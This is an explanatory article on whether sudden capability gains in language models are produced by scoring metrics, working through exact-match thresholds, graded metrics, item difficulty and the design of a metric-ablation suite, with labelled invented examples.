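# Testing whether sudden capability gains are general by changing the metric across many tasks

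## What is a sudden capability gain, and why might the metric be responsible?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually build these models in a series of increasing size and test them all on the same tasks. Larger models score somewhat better than smaller ones on most tasks, but on some tasks scores stay near zero, or near what guessing would get, for several sizes in a row and then rise steeply from one size to the next. Such a rise is called a sudden capability gain, or jump for short. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how much of the suddenness comes from the models and how much from the scoring rules. One way to find out is to rescore the same models under other rules, on many tasks, and see which jumps remain.

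### Scale and the smooth curve

"Scale" covers the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied all three and used cross-entropy loss to measure how well the resulting models predicted text, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.1 gives about 2.30. The pre-training loss is the average over a large body of text of the kind used in training.

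A scaling curve plots a score against scale, and for this loss the curve is very regular. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and training, the loss follows L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 for both small and large models. Some of their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer with such a curve can train a few cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

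The loss is an average over all kinds of text, however, and sums or logic puzzles make up very little of it. Performance on one task can therefore change quickly while the average loss changes smoothly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

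### The 2022 claim

Arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden gain. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems of each type. The prompt contained a few solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. On three-digit addition, as Ganguli and colleagues summarise the results, every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, the 13-billion model scored 8%, and the 175-billion model scored 80%. Memorisation can explain little of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. The sharp gains were limited to some tasks. On five word puzzles, such as restoring a scrambled word, the same models mostly improved smoothly with size, although all of them failed at reversing a word.

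*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a scaling curve, performance stays flat at about the level of guessing, then climbs well above it. The paper's arithmetic example came from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's performance began to climb at 13 billion parameters, and that of Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

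Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo separated two properties in this definition in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They are sharpness, meaning the ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and unpredictability, meaning nobody can say beforehand at what scale this will happen. Either property can occur without the other. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that scores on individual BIG-bench tasks may also stay level, get worse or vacillate as models grow. A curve that vacillates is hard to extrapolate even if it has no sudden jump.

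Evidence that a gain is not sharp may not show that it was predictable. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that showing a jump disappears under another metric does not explain how to predict which metrics will show one, or when. Sharpness also depends on the spacing of the models. The GPT-3 series has nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold step. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written the year after the paper, Wei grants that a denser series might show a smooth climb, but he argues that no one could have predicted the climb from the flat part of the curve.

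### Five ways to score an answer

A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs or probabilities on a task into a number. Pass-or-fail metrics score each item 1 or 0, while graded metrics record partial progress. The sum in the table comes from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), and the other items are invented for illustration.

| Metric | Type | Small item | Score |
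|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Pass-or-fail | For 4237 + 5487 the model writes 2724; the right answer is 9724 | 0 |
| Token edit distance | Graded | The same answer, counting each digit as one token | 1 (one token to replace; 0 is perfect) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Pass-or-fail | Of four options, the right one gets probability 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40 | 0 (the model's top option is wrong) |
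| Log-probability of the answer | Graded | The same four options | ln 0.30 ≈ −1.20 (0 is perfect) |
| Brier score | Graded | On a yes-or-no question, the right answer gets probability 0.40 | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 (0 is perfect) |

Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the same yes-or-no question and give the right answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.49 and 0.51. Their accuracy is 0, 0 and 1, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.26 and 0.24, and their log-probabilities are −2.30, −0.71 and −0.67. Nearly all the improvement happens between the first two models, but accuracy rises only between the last two, which hardly differ. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete whose jump height grows steadily with training, while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply around the time she can jump one metre. Exact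 match on a long answer is stricter than accuracy on a yes-or-no question, because every token has to be right.

Graded metrics also have problems. Berti and colleagues object that edit distance measures the similarity between strings of symbols, which is a doubtful guide to arithmetic. The answer 2724 is only one digit away from the correct answer, but it is off by 7,000. Wei objects that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Both objections are reasons not to treat the graded score as a truer measure of whether a model can add. They matter less if the score is used only to check whether the models were changing while accuracy stayed flat.

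### The early observation in BIG-bench

That check is older than the dispute. Some 450 researchers assembled the little over 200 tasks in BIG-bench. Its organisers, Srivastava and colleagues, devised an index of "breakthroughness" for tasks on which scores jumped at some scale; a modified form of arithmetic and the identification of chemical elements ranked high on it. According to Berti and colleagues, the jumps disappeared when the organisers switched to smoother metrics that allow partial credit. Wei also credits the organisers with showing that the log-probability of the right answer improves smoothly with scale. Cross-entropy is the negative of that log-probability, so accuracy can jump on a task while cross-entropy falls steadily.

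The 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* had already reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly. It also describes asking models of different sizes for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models put no significant probability on the right names, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly throughout, so a smooth loss doesn't rule out recognisable stages in what a model can do.

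Wei and colleagues tested whether smaller models were improving in ways that accuracy didn't measure, using six BIG-bench tasks that they had classed as emergent for LaMDA. On all six, cross-entropy loss fell even where accuracy was flat, which showed some improvement. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve bent at the same scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong options at first moved together, and accuracy climbed only around the scale where they diverged. Wei and colleagues attributed the joint movement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, so some of the improvement in loss may have had nothing to do with telling right options from wrong ones.

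In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generalized the BIG-bench observation, arguing that the choice of metric probably explains the jumps reported until then. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that it explains only some of them.

### Metric ablation and the meanings of "general"

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a system and keeps the rest fixed. A metric ablation changes only the scoring. The tasks and models stay the same, and in the cleanest version researchers score the same answers with each metric, so any change in the shape of the curve must come from the metric. (Log-probability and Brier score also require the model's probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks on any claim of emergence, including varying the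 prompts, removing the solved examples and looking for changes inside the network that precede the visible jump. These checks don't test the effect of the scoring, so they complement a metric ablation but cannot replace it.

Re-scoring a single task shows little about other tasks. A jump that survives may still come from a peculiarity of that task, such as its answer format or training text that happened to cover it. Even if the jump vanishes, jumps on other tasks may not. Wei's counterexample is the transliteration of phonetic symbols, where even the cross-entropy curve keeps a large kink. As Schaeffer and his co-authors point out, BIG-bench pairs 220 tasks with several metrics and several model families, and among so many combinations a few will probably look like jumps by chance. Studying only the most striking curve can therefore mislead. A metric-ablation suite addresses these problems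 by using a set of tasks on which researchers apply the same changes of metric to the same models. The term describes a kind of study and is not the name of an established benchmark.

Such a suite can test whether a jump is general, which can mean at least four things here. A jump is general across metrics if it appears under both graded and pass-or-fail scoring. Wei and colleagues reported three written-answer tasks on which every available metric, including partial credit, turned sharply upward.

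Whether a gain is general across tasks is a separate question, and breadth of subject matter alone can't settle it. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while those of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues suggested that answering knowledge questions in general might require passing such a size threshold. But all 57 subjects share one multiple-choice format and one pass-or-fail metric, so a common threshold could also mean that the models had learned to handle the format.

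A jump is general across model families if it comes at the same point in each. Measured by parameter count, it often does not. LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 to begin doing arithmetic, and a 62-billion-parameter model from Google's PaLM family beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed to. Pre-training loss may be a better measure for comparing families. Finally, a jump is general across training runs if it recurs when developers train the same design again from a different random seed. The 2022 curves cannot show whether this happens, because each point on them is a single model.

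Whether the metric is responsible for sudden gains matters for forecasting and safety. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* likens investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", since the developer can expect valuable new abilities without knowing which. If jumps are mostly a product of scoring, graded metrics on small models might reveal some of these abilities a little early. If they are general changes in the models, re-scoring will give less warning, and several abilities may arrive together. Even if scoring explains most jumps, good forecasts aren't guaranteed. *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that real tasks often chain many steps together, and that nobody may know how to break a task into predictable parts before some model has solved it. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues raised the safety concern that a harmful ability could appear at a scale where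 smaller models had shown no sign of it. Developers who tie extra safeguards to a capability threshold often rely on pass-or-fail tests of dangerous tasks. A model that scores zero on such a test could be nowhere near the threshold or a single step short of it.

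## How can a threshold turn smooth progress into a jump?

Exact match requires every token to be right, so it becomes stricter as answers get longer. The definition of the loss determines how much stricter, and the effect is large enough to make steady improvement look like an ability appearing suddenly.

### From one token to a whole answer

Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, a model whose loss on the correct token is l produces that token with probability exp(−l). An answer of L tokens is fully correct only if every token is correct. If the tokens are independent and each has the same probability of being correct, the probability of a fully correct answer is exp(−l) raised to the power L, or exp(−L × l). In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo combined this formula with the assumption that the loss falls smoothly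 as models grow.

As an invented example, suppose the loss per token is l = 2 × (N/10^8)^(−0.5), where N is the number of parameters. The loss then falls smoothly, by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in N.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Success, 1 token | Success, 5 tokens | Success, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.000 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 17.3 |
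| 10^9 | 0.632 | 0.531 | 0.042 | 0.000003 | 9.4 |
| 10^10 | 0.200 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 3.6 |
| 10^11 | 0.063 | 0.939 | 0.729 | 0.282 | 1.2 |
| 10^12 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.670 | 0.4 |

The last column shows roughly what token edit distance measures. On twenty-token answers, the second model makes about half as many mistakes as the first, yet both score almost zero. The third makes fewer than four mistakes per answer and still scores under 2%. The next two models score 28% and 67%.

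The formula assumes that tokens are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the others right. Schaeffer and his co-authors admit in a footnote that this is not true, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published jumps. The error can be large. At 10^10 parameters each token is right 81.9% of the time, so the formula gives an exact-match score of 36.8% for five tokens. The score would be 81.9% if every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, and about 9% if no answer contained more than one mistake.

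Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, start from the chain rule of probability instead. The probability of a whole answer equals the product of each token's probability given that all the earlier tokens are right, whether or not errors are independent. To reach a formula of the same form, they assume that one particular sequence of tokens accounts for nearly all of the model's chance of being right, that a good enough model could bring the loss on every token down to zero, and that the loss falls at the same rate for all tokens. The first assumption is doubtful for programming problems, which usually have many correct solutions.

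Long tasks test whether the success rate stays constant from step to step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, got through fifteen turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own mistakes, since accuracy on later turns dropped when the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

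Exact match depends only on how accurate a model is on each turn when all earlier turns were correct, because a single mistake makes the whole answer fail. Using the average accuracy over all turns in the formula will therefore underestimate how often these models finish a long task, and using the accuracy on the first turn will overestimate it.

### Why longer answers delay the climb without steepening it

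The success rates for one, five and twenty tokens follow the same curve in three positions on the logarithmic scale axis that researchers normally use, even though they look like curves of different steepness. In the example, making the answer L times longer has the same effect as dividing the parameter count by L², so the five-token curve lies to the right of the one-token curve by a factor of 25, and the twenty-token curve by a factor of 400. For each length, rising from 10% to 90% takes a roughly 480-fold increase in parameters, and a tenfold increase adds at most 40 percentage points. The one-token curve looks gradual because the smallest model is already partway up it. With twenty tokens, the range of the five models includes the flat stretch before the rise.

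The exponent determines how steep the climb is. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5, the same climb would take a 22-fold increase. With 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for the average loss, it would take an increase of more than seventeen orders of magnitude, which is too gradual to count as a jump. So a strict metric can turn smooth progress into a jump only if the loss on the task's own answers falls much faster than the average loss on ordinary text.

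The same mathematics applies when the horizontal axis is the number of attempts a model gets at a problem. *DecompRL* (2026) starts from the common finding that the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. When the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the pass rate follows a Gumbel curve, a lopsided S whose width depends only on the power law's exponent.

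Scores on real benchmarks can also follow this form. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, where C is the training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Accuracy on some benchmarks first accelerated and then levelled off, which an ordinary power law cannot fit because it bends only one way. Using only the smaller runs, they predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing because such low scores are noisy. Their result is therefore evidence about the shape of the rise in accuracy, but it does not show that anyone could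 have forecast the rise from the flat part of the curve.

### Item thresholds and pass marks

Deciding whether a model has an ability can involve two kinds of cut-off. An item threshold is the condition an answer must meet to count as correct, such as having all twenty tokens right. A pass mark is the average score above which someone declares the ability present. Changing the item threshold changes the scores and therefore the shape of the curve, whereas changing the pass mark only moves the point on the curve at which the ability is declared present.

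In the example, the arrival falls at N = 10^8 × (2L / −ln s)^2, where s is the pass mark as a fraction.

| Answer length | 10% pass mark | 50% pass mark | 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 7.5 × 10^7 | 8.3 × 10^8 | 3.6 × 10^10 |
| 5 tokens | 1.9 × 10^9 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 9.0 × 10^11 |
| 20 tokens | 3.0 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

Lowering the mark from 50% to 10% makes the ability appear in models eleven times smaller, while raising it from 50% to 90% delays it until models are 43 times larger. Given identical scores on twenty-token answers, a researcher using the 10% mark would report that the ability arrives at 30 billion parameters, while one using the 90% mark would expect it at 14 trillion. The timing is distorted further because models are available only at certain sizes. With a 50% mark, the five-token ability would first appear in the model with 10^11 parameters,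 which is about five times the size at which the curve crosses the mark.

Pass marks matter in the same way when measuring how long a task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues show that a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps at pass mark s, if every step succeeds with a constant probability p and the model never corrects a mistake. A model that gets 99% of steps right manages about 229 steps at a 10% pass mark, 69 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Raising its step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes all three lengths about ten times longer.

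### Cutting a hidden score at a threshold

Exact match is one case of a more general pattern described in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Every answer has a hidden continuous score, Z, and the benchmark records only whether Z exceeds a threshold. If Z rises with the logarithm of model size and is the same for every answer, the benchmark score goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

In practice, Z varies from answer to answer, and how much it varies determines how abrupt the change looks. Suppose Z averages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for five models, each ten times larger than the last, and the threshold is 3.5. If Z follows a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the models score 0, 0, 2, 98 and 100%. With a standard deviation of 2, they score 11, 23, 40, 60 and 77%. The average of Z rises steadily in both cases, but the score jumps only in the first.

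Schaeffer and his co-authors produced such a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures from CIFAR100, a standard image collection, and the average error fell smoothly as they widened the networks' narrowest layer. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed, for some cut-offs, to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild pictures. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt gains in ability there.

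### Choosing the most probable option

In a multiple-choice test, the threshold for each item is the probability of the most likely wrong option, which differs from item to item and may change as models grow. An item's score flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option's probability passes that threshold, however small the last improvement, just as the yes-or-no question flipped between probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. Accuracy on the whole test jumps only if many items cross their thresholds at about the same model size, and rises gradually if the crossings are scattered.

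Written answers can behave in the same way. The formula exp(−L × l) applies when the model samples each token according to its probabilities. If the model always writes its most probable token, a correct token with a probability of 0.6 may appear every time rather than 60% of the time. The answer then changes from wrong to right at the model size where every correct token has become the most probable one at its position.

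Guessing complicates pass marks on these tests. Random guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, so the curve starts there instead of at zero. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this by computing (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q is the accuracy and Q_random is the score from guessing. They estimate Q_random from ten very small models. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes 20% and a raw pass mark of 50% becomes 33%. On a yes-or-no test, the same 50% pass mark becomes zero, so using one raw pass mark for a whole set of tasks may require scores well above guessing on some tasks and no better than guessing on others.

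### The scale axis and the gaps in the ladder

On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase takes up the same width. This suits a developer deciding whether to build a model ten times larger, but it also affects how sudden a curve looks. On an ordinary axis from zero to 10^12 parameters, the first four models in the example would fall in the leftmost tenth. The twenty-token curve would steepen only up to about 1.8 × 10^10 parameters, less than 2% of the way along, and then flatten. A reader would probably describe it as fast early progress with diminishing returns. On the logarithmic axis, the same curve keeps steepening until 1.6 × 10^11 parameters, where the score is 37%, and a reader would describe it as a long wait followed by a jump.

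Wide gaps between model sizes also make a jump look larger. If nobody had trained the model with 10^11 parameters, the twenty-token scores would be 0, 0, 2 and 67%, with a rise of 65 points in the last step. If developers added models between the existing ones, the scores from 10^10 upwards would be 2, 11, 28, 49 and 67%, and no step would exceed 21 points. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that when a metric raises an underlying quantity to a high power, a few widely spaced points on its curve look like an emergent ability. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and his co-authors could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase. A small test set makes such a step look even sharper, because low success rates are likely to be measured as zero.

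### Easy and hard items

Most real tests mix easy and hard items, and the mixture changes the shape of the average curve. In test theory, each item has a characteristic curve, which gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) describes this curve as S-shaped, with two parameters. Difficulty moves the curve left or right, and discrimination sets its slope.

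In this example, ability is measured by the logarithm of the parameter count, and each item's success rate rises from 2% to 98% over a hundredfold increase in size. If all the items reach 50% at 10^10 parameters, models with 10^8, 10^9, 10^10, 10^11 and 10^12 parameters score 0, 2, 50, 98 and 100%. If instead a fifth of the items reach 50% at each of these five sizes, the scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average then rises in a straight line, even though each item's success rate rises as abruptly as before.

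A smooth average is weak evidence that a model improves smoothly on each item. *DecompRL* interprets its Gumbel curve as a spread of difficulty across problems, with each problem's difficulty set by the hardest of its requirements. A curve of that shape could arise if performance on every item improves gradually, or if it jumps on each item at a different model size.

Mixing easy and hard items can also hide progress and then exaggerate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an average may stay flat while a model improves on hard items, if it gets worse on easy ones. Suppose four successive models score 60, 50, 40 and 60% on the easy half of a test and 0, 10, 20 and 30% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 30, 30, 30 and 45%, although the hard-half score rose by ten points each time.

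Benchmarks differ in how much their items vary. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts items that are nearly alike in difficulty and discrimination with items that range smoothly from easy to hard. Other things being equal, the nearly alike items should produce a steeper curve. An arithmetic task in which every sum has the same number of digits comes close to having such items, which may be one reason arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden gain.

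Forecasters have dealt with varying difficulty by grouping problems that are similarly hard. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before the model had finished training. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It assumed that minus the average logarithm of the pass rate would fall as a power of compute. The predictions were good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Averaging logarithms gives more weight to hard problems than averaging pass rates does. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is 45%, while the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3%.

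Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each problem before averaging. They used results from smaller models to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, and this method was more accurate than fitting a single curve to the whole test in three of four cases. It was less accurate on the fourth, which involved guessing films from emoji.

### What the mathematics can and cannot establish

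The derivation proves that a steadily falling loss is enough to produce a long flat stretch and then a steep climb under exact match, so such a curve is not by itself evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the models. But the derivation assumes that the loss is smooth. If the loss on some task has a kink, exact match will turn that into a jump too, and no one can tell from the score alone whether the loss was smooth or kinked. Schaeffer and his co-authors stress that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

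GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. For the formula to reproduce this rise, the loss on the whole answer must have fallen from about 2.5 to 0.22, which requires an exponent of about 0.93. The same curve gives scores below 1% for models under 6 billion parameters, which is consistent with the results. But an exponent can always be chosen to fit two points, and the small models' scores are too close to zero to test it. Even if the formula is right, it does not explain why the loss on sums should fall so much faster than the average loss. The models might have steadily improved at the same procedure, or the larger model might have learned a new procedure.

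A denser series of models allows a stricter check. If the formula holds, minus the logarithm of the success rate falls by the same factor at every tenfold step, as it does for every answer length in the invented example. Hu and colleagues prove that when several steps are combined, each with its own exponent, this factor can only shrink as models grow. Suppose that the easy part of an answer contributes losses of 30, 3, 0.3 and 0.03 for four models, and the hard part 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The total falls by a factor of 5, then 2.9, then 2.2, because the hard part makes up a growing share of it. If the factor grows instead, multiplying steps that each follow a power law cannot be the cause. Hu and colleagues found growing factors on five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, but they had only 20 questions per task and their largest model was small.

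Fitting curves to accuracy is less decisive. Krajewski and colleagues also tried an equation with a built-in bend, which represents a change in the rate of progress. It predicted the larger runs better than their smooth formula on six of the twelve benchmarks and worse on the other six. The smooth formula also combines answer length and the difficulty of each token in a single constant, A, and it fits multiple-choice tests on which the model writes no long answer. A good fit therefore does not show that exact match on long answers caused the shape.

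Re-scoring the same models with a graded metric tests more directly whether the threshold causes the jump, and the jump does not always disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score or with the probability of the correct option, so pass-or-fail scoring of each item cannot fully explain the jump on those two exams.

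## How is a metric-ablation suite designed?

To re-score many tasks this way, the designers of a metric-ablation suite must choose the tasks, models, metrics and thresholds, and define what counts as a jump. Each study cited below carries out part of this design.

### Choosing the tasks

The tasks need to differ in subject, answer format and answer length. If scores rise together on ten arithmetic tasks with long written answers, the models may have learned arithmetic, or exact-match scoring may have affected all ten in the same way. Designers can separate these explanations by presenting the same content in two formats and by varying answer length while testing the same skill. The table outlines an invented suite of eight tasks.

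| Task | Subject | Answer format | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 2, 4 or 8 digits | Arithmetic | Written | 2 to 9 digits |
| The same sums with four options | Arithmetic | Letter | 1 token |
| Naming elements from their atomic numbers | Chemistry | Written | A few tokens |
| Exam questions with four options | Mixed | Letter | 1 token |
| The same questions without options | Mixed | Written | A few tokens |
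| Transliterating phonetic symbols | Language | Written | A sentence |
| Preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair | Grammar | None | None |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | Copying | Next token | 1 token |

If the models' scores jump on the multiple-choice sums but not on the written sums, the models have probably learned to answer with a letter. The grammar task avoids this problem because the model never writes an answer. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) used a test of this kind called BLiMP, which covers 67 types of grammatical contrast with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. A pair counted as correct if the model had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the grammatical sentence than on the ungrammatical one.

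They also found faulty items. Some supposedly ungrammatical sentences are acceptable on another reading, and some pairs use quite different verbs, so a model may prefer one sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar. Designers should read a sample of items before running anything, because a flat curve on a faulty task is weak evidence about the models.

### Fixing the models and storing their outputs

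A scale ladder works best if its models share a design, training data and training method and differ only in scale. Few developers release many such models, but checkpoints saved during one training run provide a denser ladder without training more models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, saved 30 checkpoints from each run. They were studying induction heads, components that help a model copy from earlier text. If A was followed by B earlier, these components make B more probable the next time A appears. Induction heads form early in training, so they saved the first checkpoint after 250,000 tokens. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo, an openly released model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to observe induction heads forming.

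The designer also has to choose the horizontal axis. Aoyama and colleagues found that with smaller batches (less text per training update), the copying components appeared after more updates but fewer tokens, so whether small batches delayed the change depends on which quantity is on the axis. Wei and colleagues plotted the same MMLU scores against compute, parameters and the model's perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Compute and perplexity gave similar curves because the two were closely correlated in the models they used. They warned that this may not hold for other model designs, and that differences in training data complicate comparisons of perplexity between model families. A suite can record compute, parameters and perplexity for each model and plot every curve against each.

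For each item, researchers should store the prompt, the model's written answer, the probability of every option and the probability of each token in the correct answer. Anyone can then apply a new metric without running the models again, which may be impossible because companies withdraw old models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* could re-score Google's LaMDA models only because BIG-bench had published their outputs. For other models that could not be queried, it had to use published scores.

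Teacher forcing gives the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens by having the model predict each token from the correct earlier ones. If the model always picks its most probable token, teacher forcing and free generation give the same exact-match score. Their partial-credit scores can differ, because a model generating freely has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Choosing metrics and thresholds

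Each task needs at least one pass-or-fail metric and several graded ones. For written answers, exact match, token edit distance and the log-probability of the whole answer are obvious choices. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds the largest loss on any single token, averaged over the test items. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give an answer a bad score, but this metric changes continuously as the model's probabilities change.

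The largest loss on any single token can show a difference between models that the total log-probability of an answer does not. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on nineteen tokens of an answer and 3 on the twentieth, while another has a loss of about 0.16 on all twenty. Both assign the whole answer a log-probability of −3.19, or a probability of about 4%. But the first model gives one required token a probability of only 5%, so it will usually write something else there. The second gives every token a probability of 85%, so it writes the whole answer correctly if it always chooses the most probable token.

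For multiple-choice tasks, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues that the probability of the right option is not enough, because a useful metric must reflect whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones. The paper also objects to the Brier score, using two models that ignore the question to show that the score can improve without any gain in this ability. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores 1.5, if the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all options. A model that gives each option 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.75.

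A suite can therefore add the margin, which is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The margin is continuous, and accuracy counts an item as correct exactly when its margin is above zero. Researchers also need to publish each metric's formula. The same paper suggests that Schaeffer and his co-authors divided the Brier score by the number of options, because one score they reported looked too low for a very small model.

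Item thresholds should also cover a range. The next table shows exact match being relaxed step by step for the twenty-token answers from the earlier invented example.

| Wrong tokens allowed | 10^8 parameters | 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 28% | 67% |
| Up to 2 | 0% | 0% | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| Up to 5 | 0% | 4% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

As the threshold loosens, the steepest rise moves from the last pair of models to the second pair and grows from 39 points to 82. So a lenient threshold does not necessarily make a curve smoother. A researcher who tried only one alternative threshold might conclude that the original jump remained, when a different jump had appeared at another model size.

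### Changing one factor, then several

Researchers start from a baseline and change one thing at a time, such as the metric, the item threshold, the answer format, the answer length or the number of test items. They can change the metric or threshold with almost no extra compute by rescoring stored outputs. Changing the format or length requires new outputs, so these tests are not strictly metric ablations, but they help explain how the metric affects the results.

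A suite needs a full grid of combinations for at least the factors likely to interact, because changing one factor at a time can miss effects that occur only in combination. In the invented example, the model with 10^10 parameters gets each token right 82% of the time, so it scores 82% on one-token answers when the metric is the share of correct tokens. Lengthening the answers to twenty tokens leaves the score at 82%, as does switching to exact match with one-token answers. Making both changes lowers it to 2%. Someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither answer length nor the metric mattered.

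### Two scores for the shape of a curve

A large grid produces too many curves to judge by eye. BIG-bench's organisers paired their breakthroughness index with a second score, linearity, which measures steady progress, and Zhao and colleagues give the formulas for both. Let y_1, y_2 and so on be the scores of the models in order of size, and let the steps be the differences between neighbouring scores. Both formulas have the same numerator, I(y), which is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes before the lowest. They divide it by different measures of a typical step:

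- Breakthroughness = I(y) / (square root of the median squared step)
- Linearity = I(y) / (square root of the mean squared step)

Metrics on which lower is better, such as edit distance, have to be reversed first.

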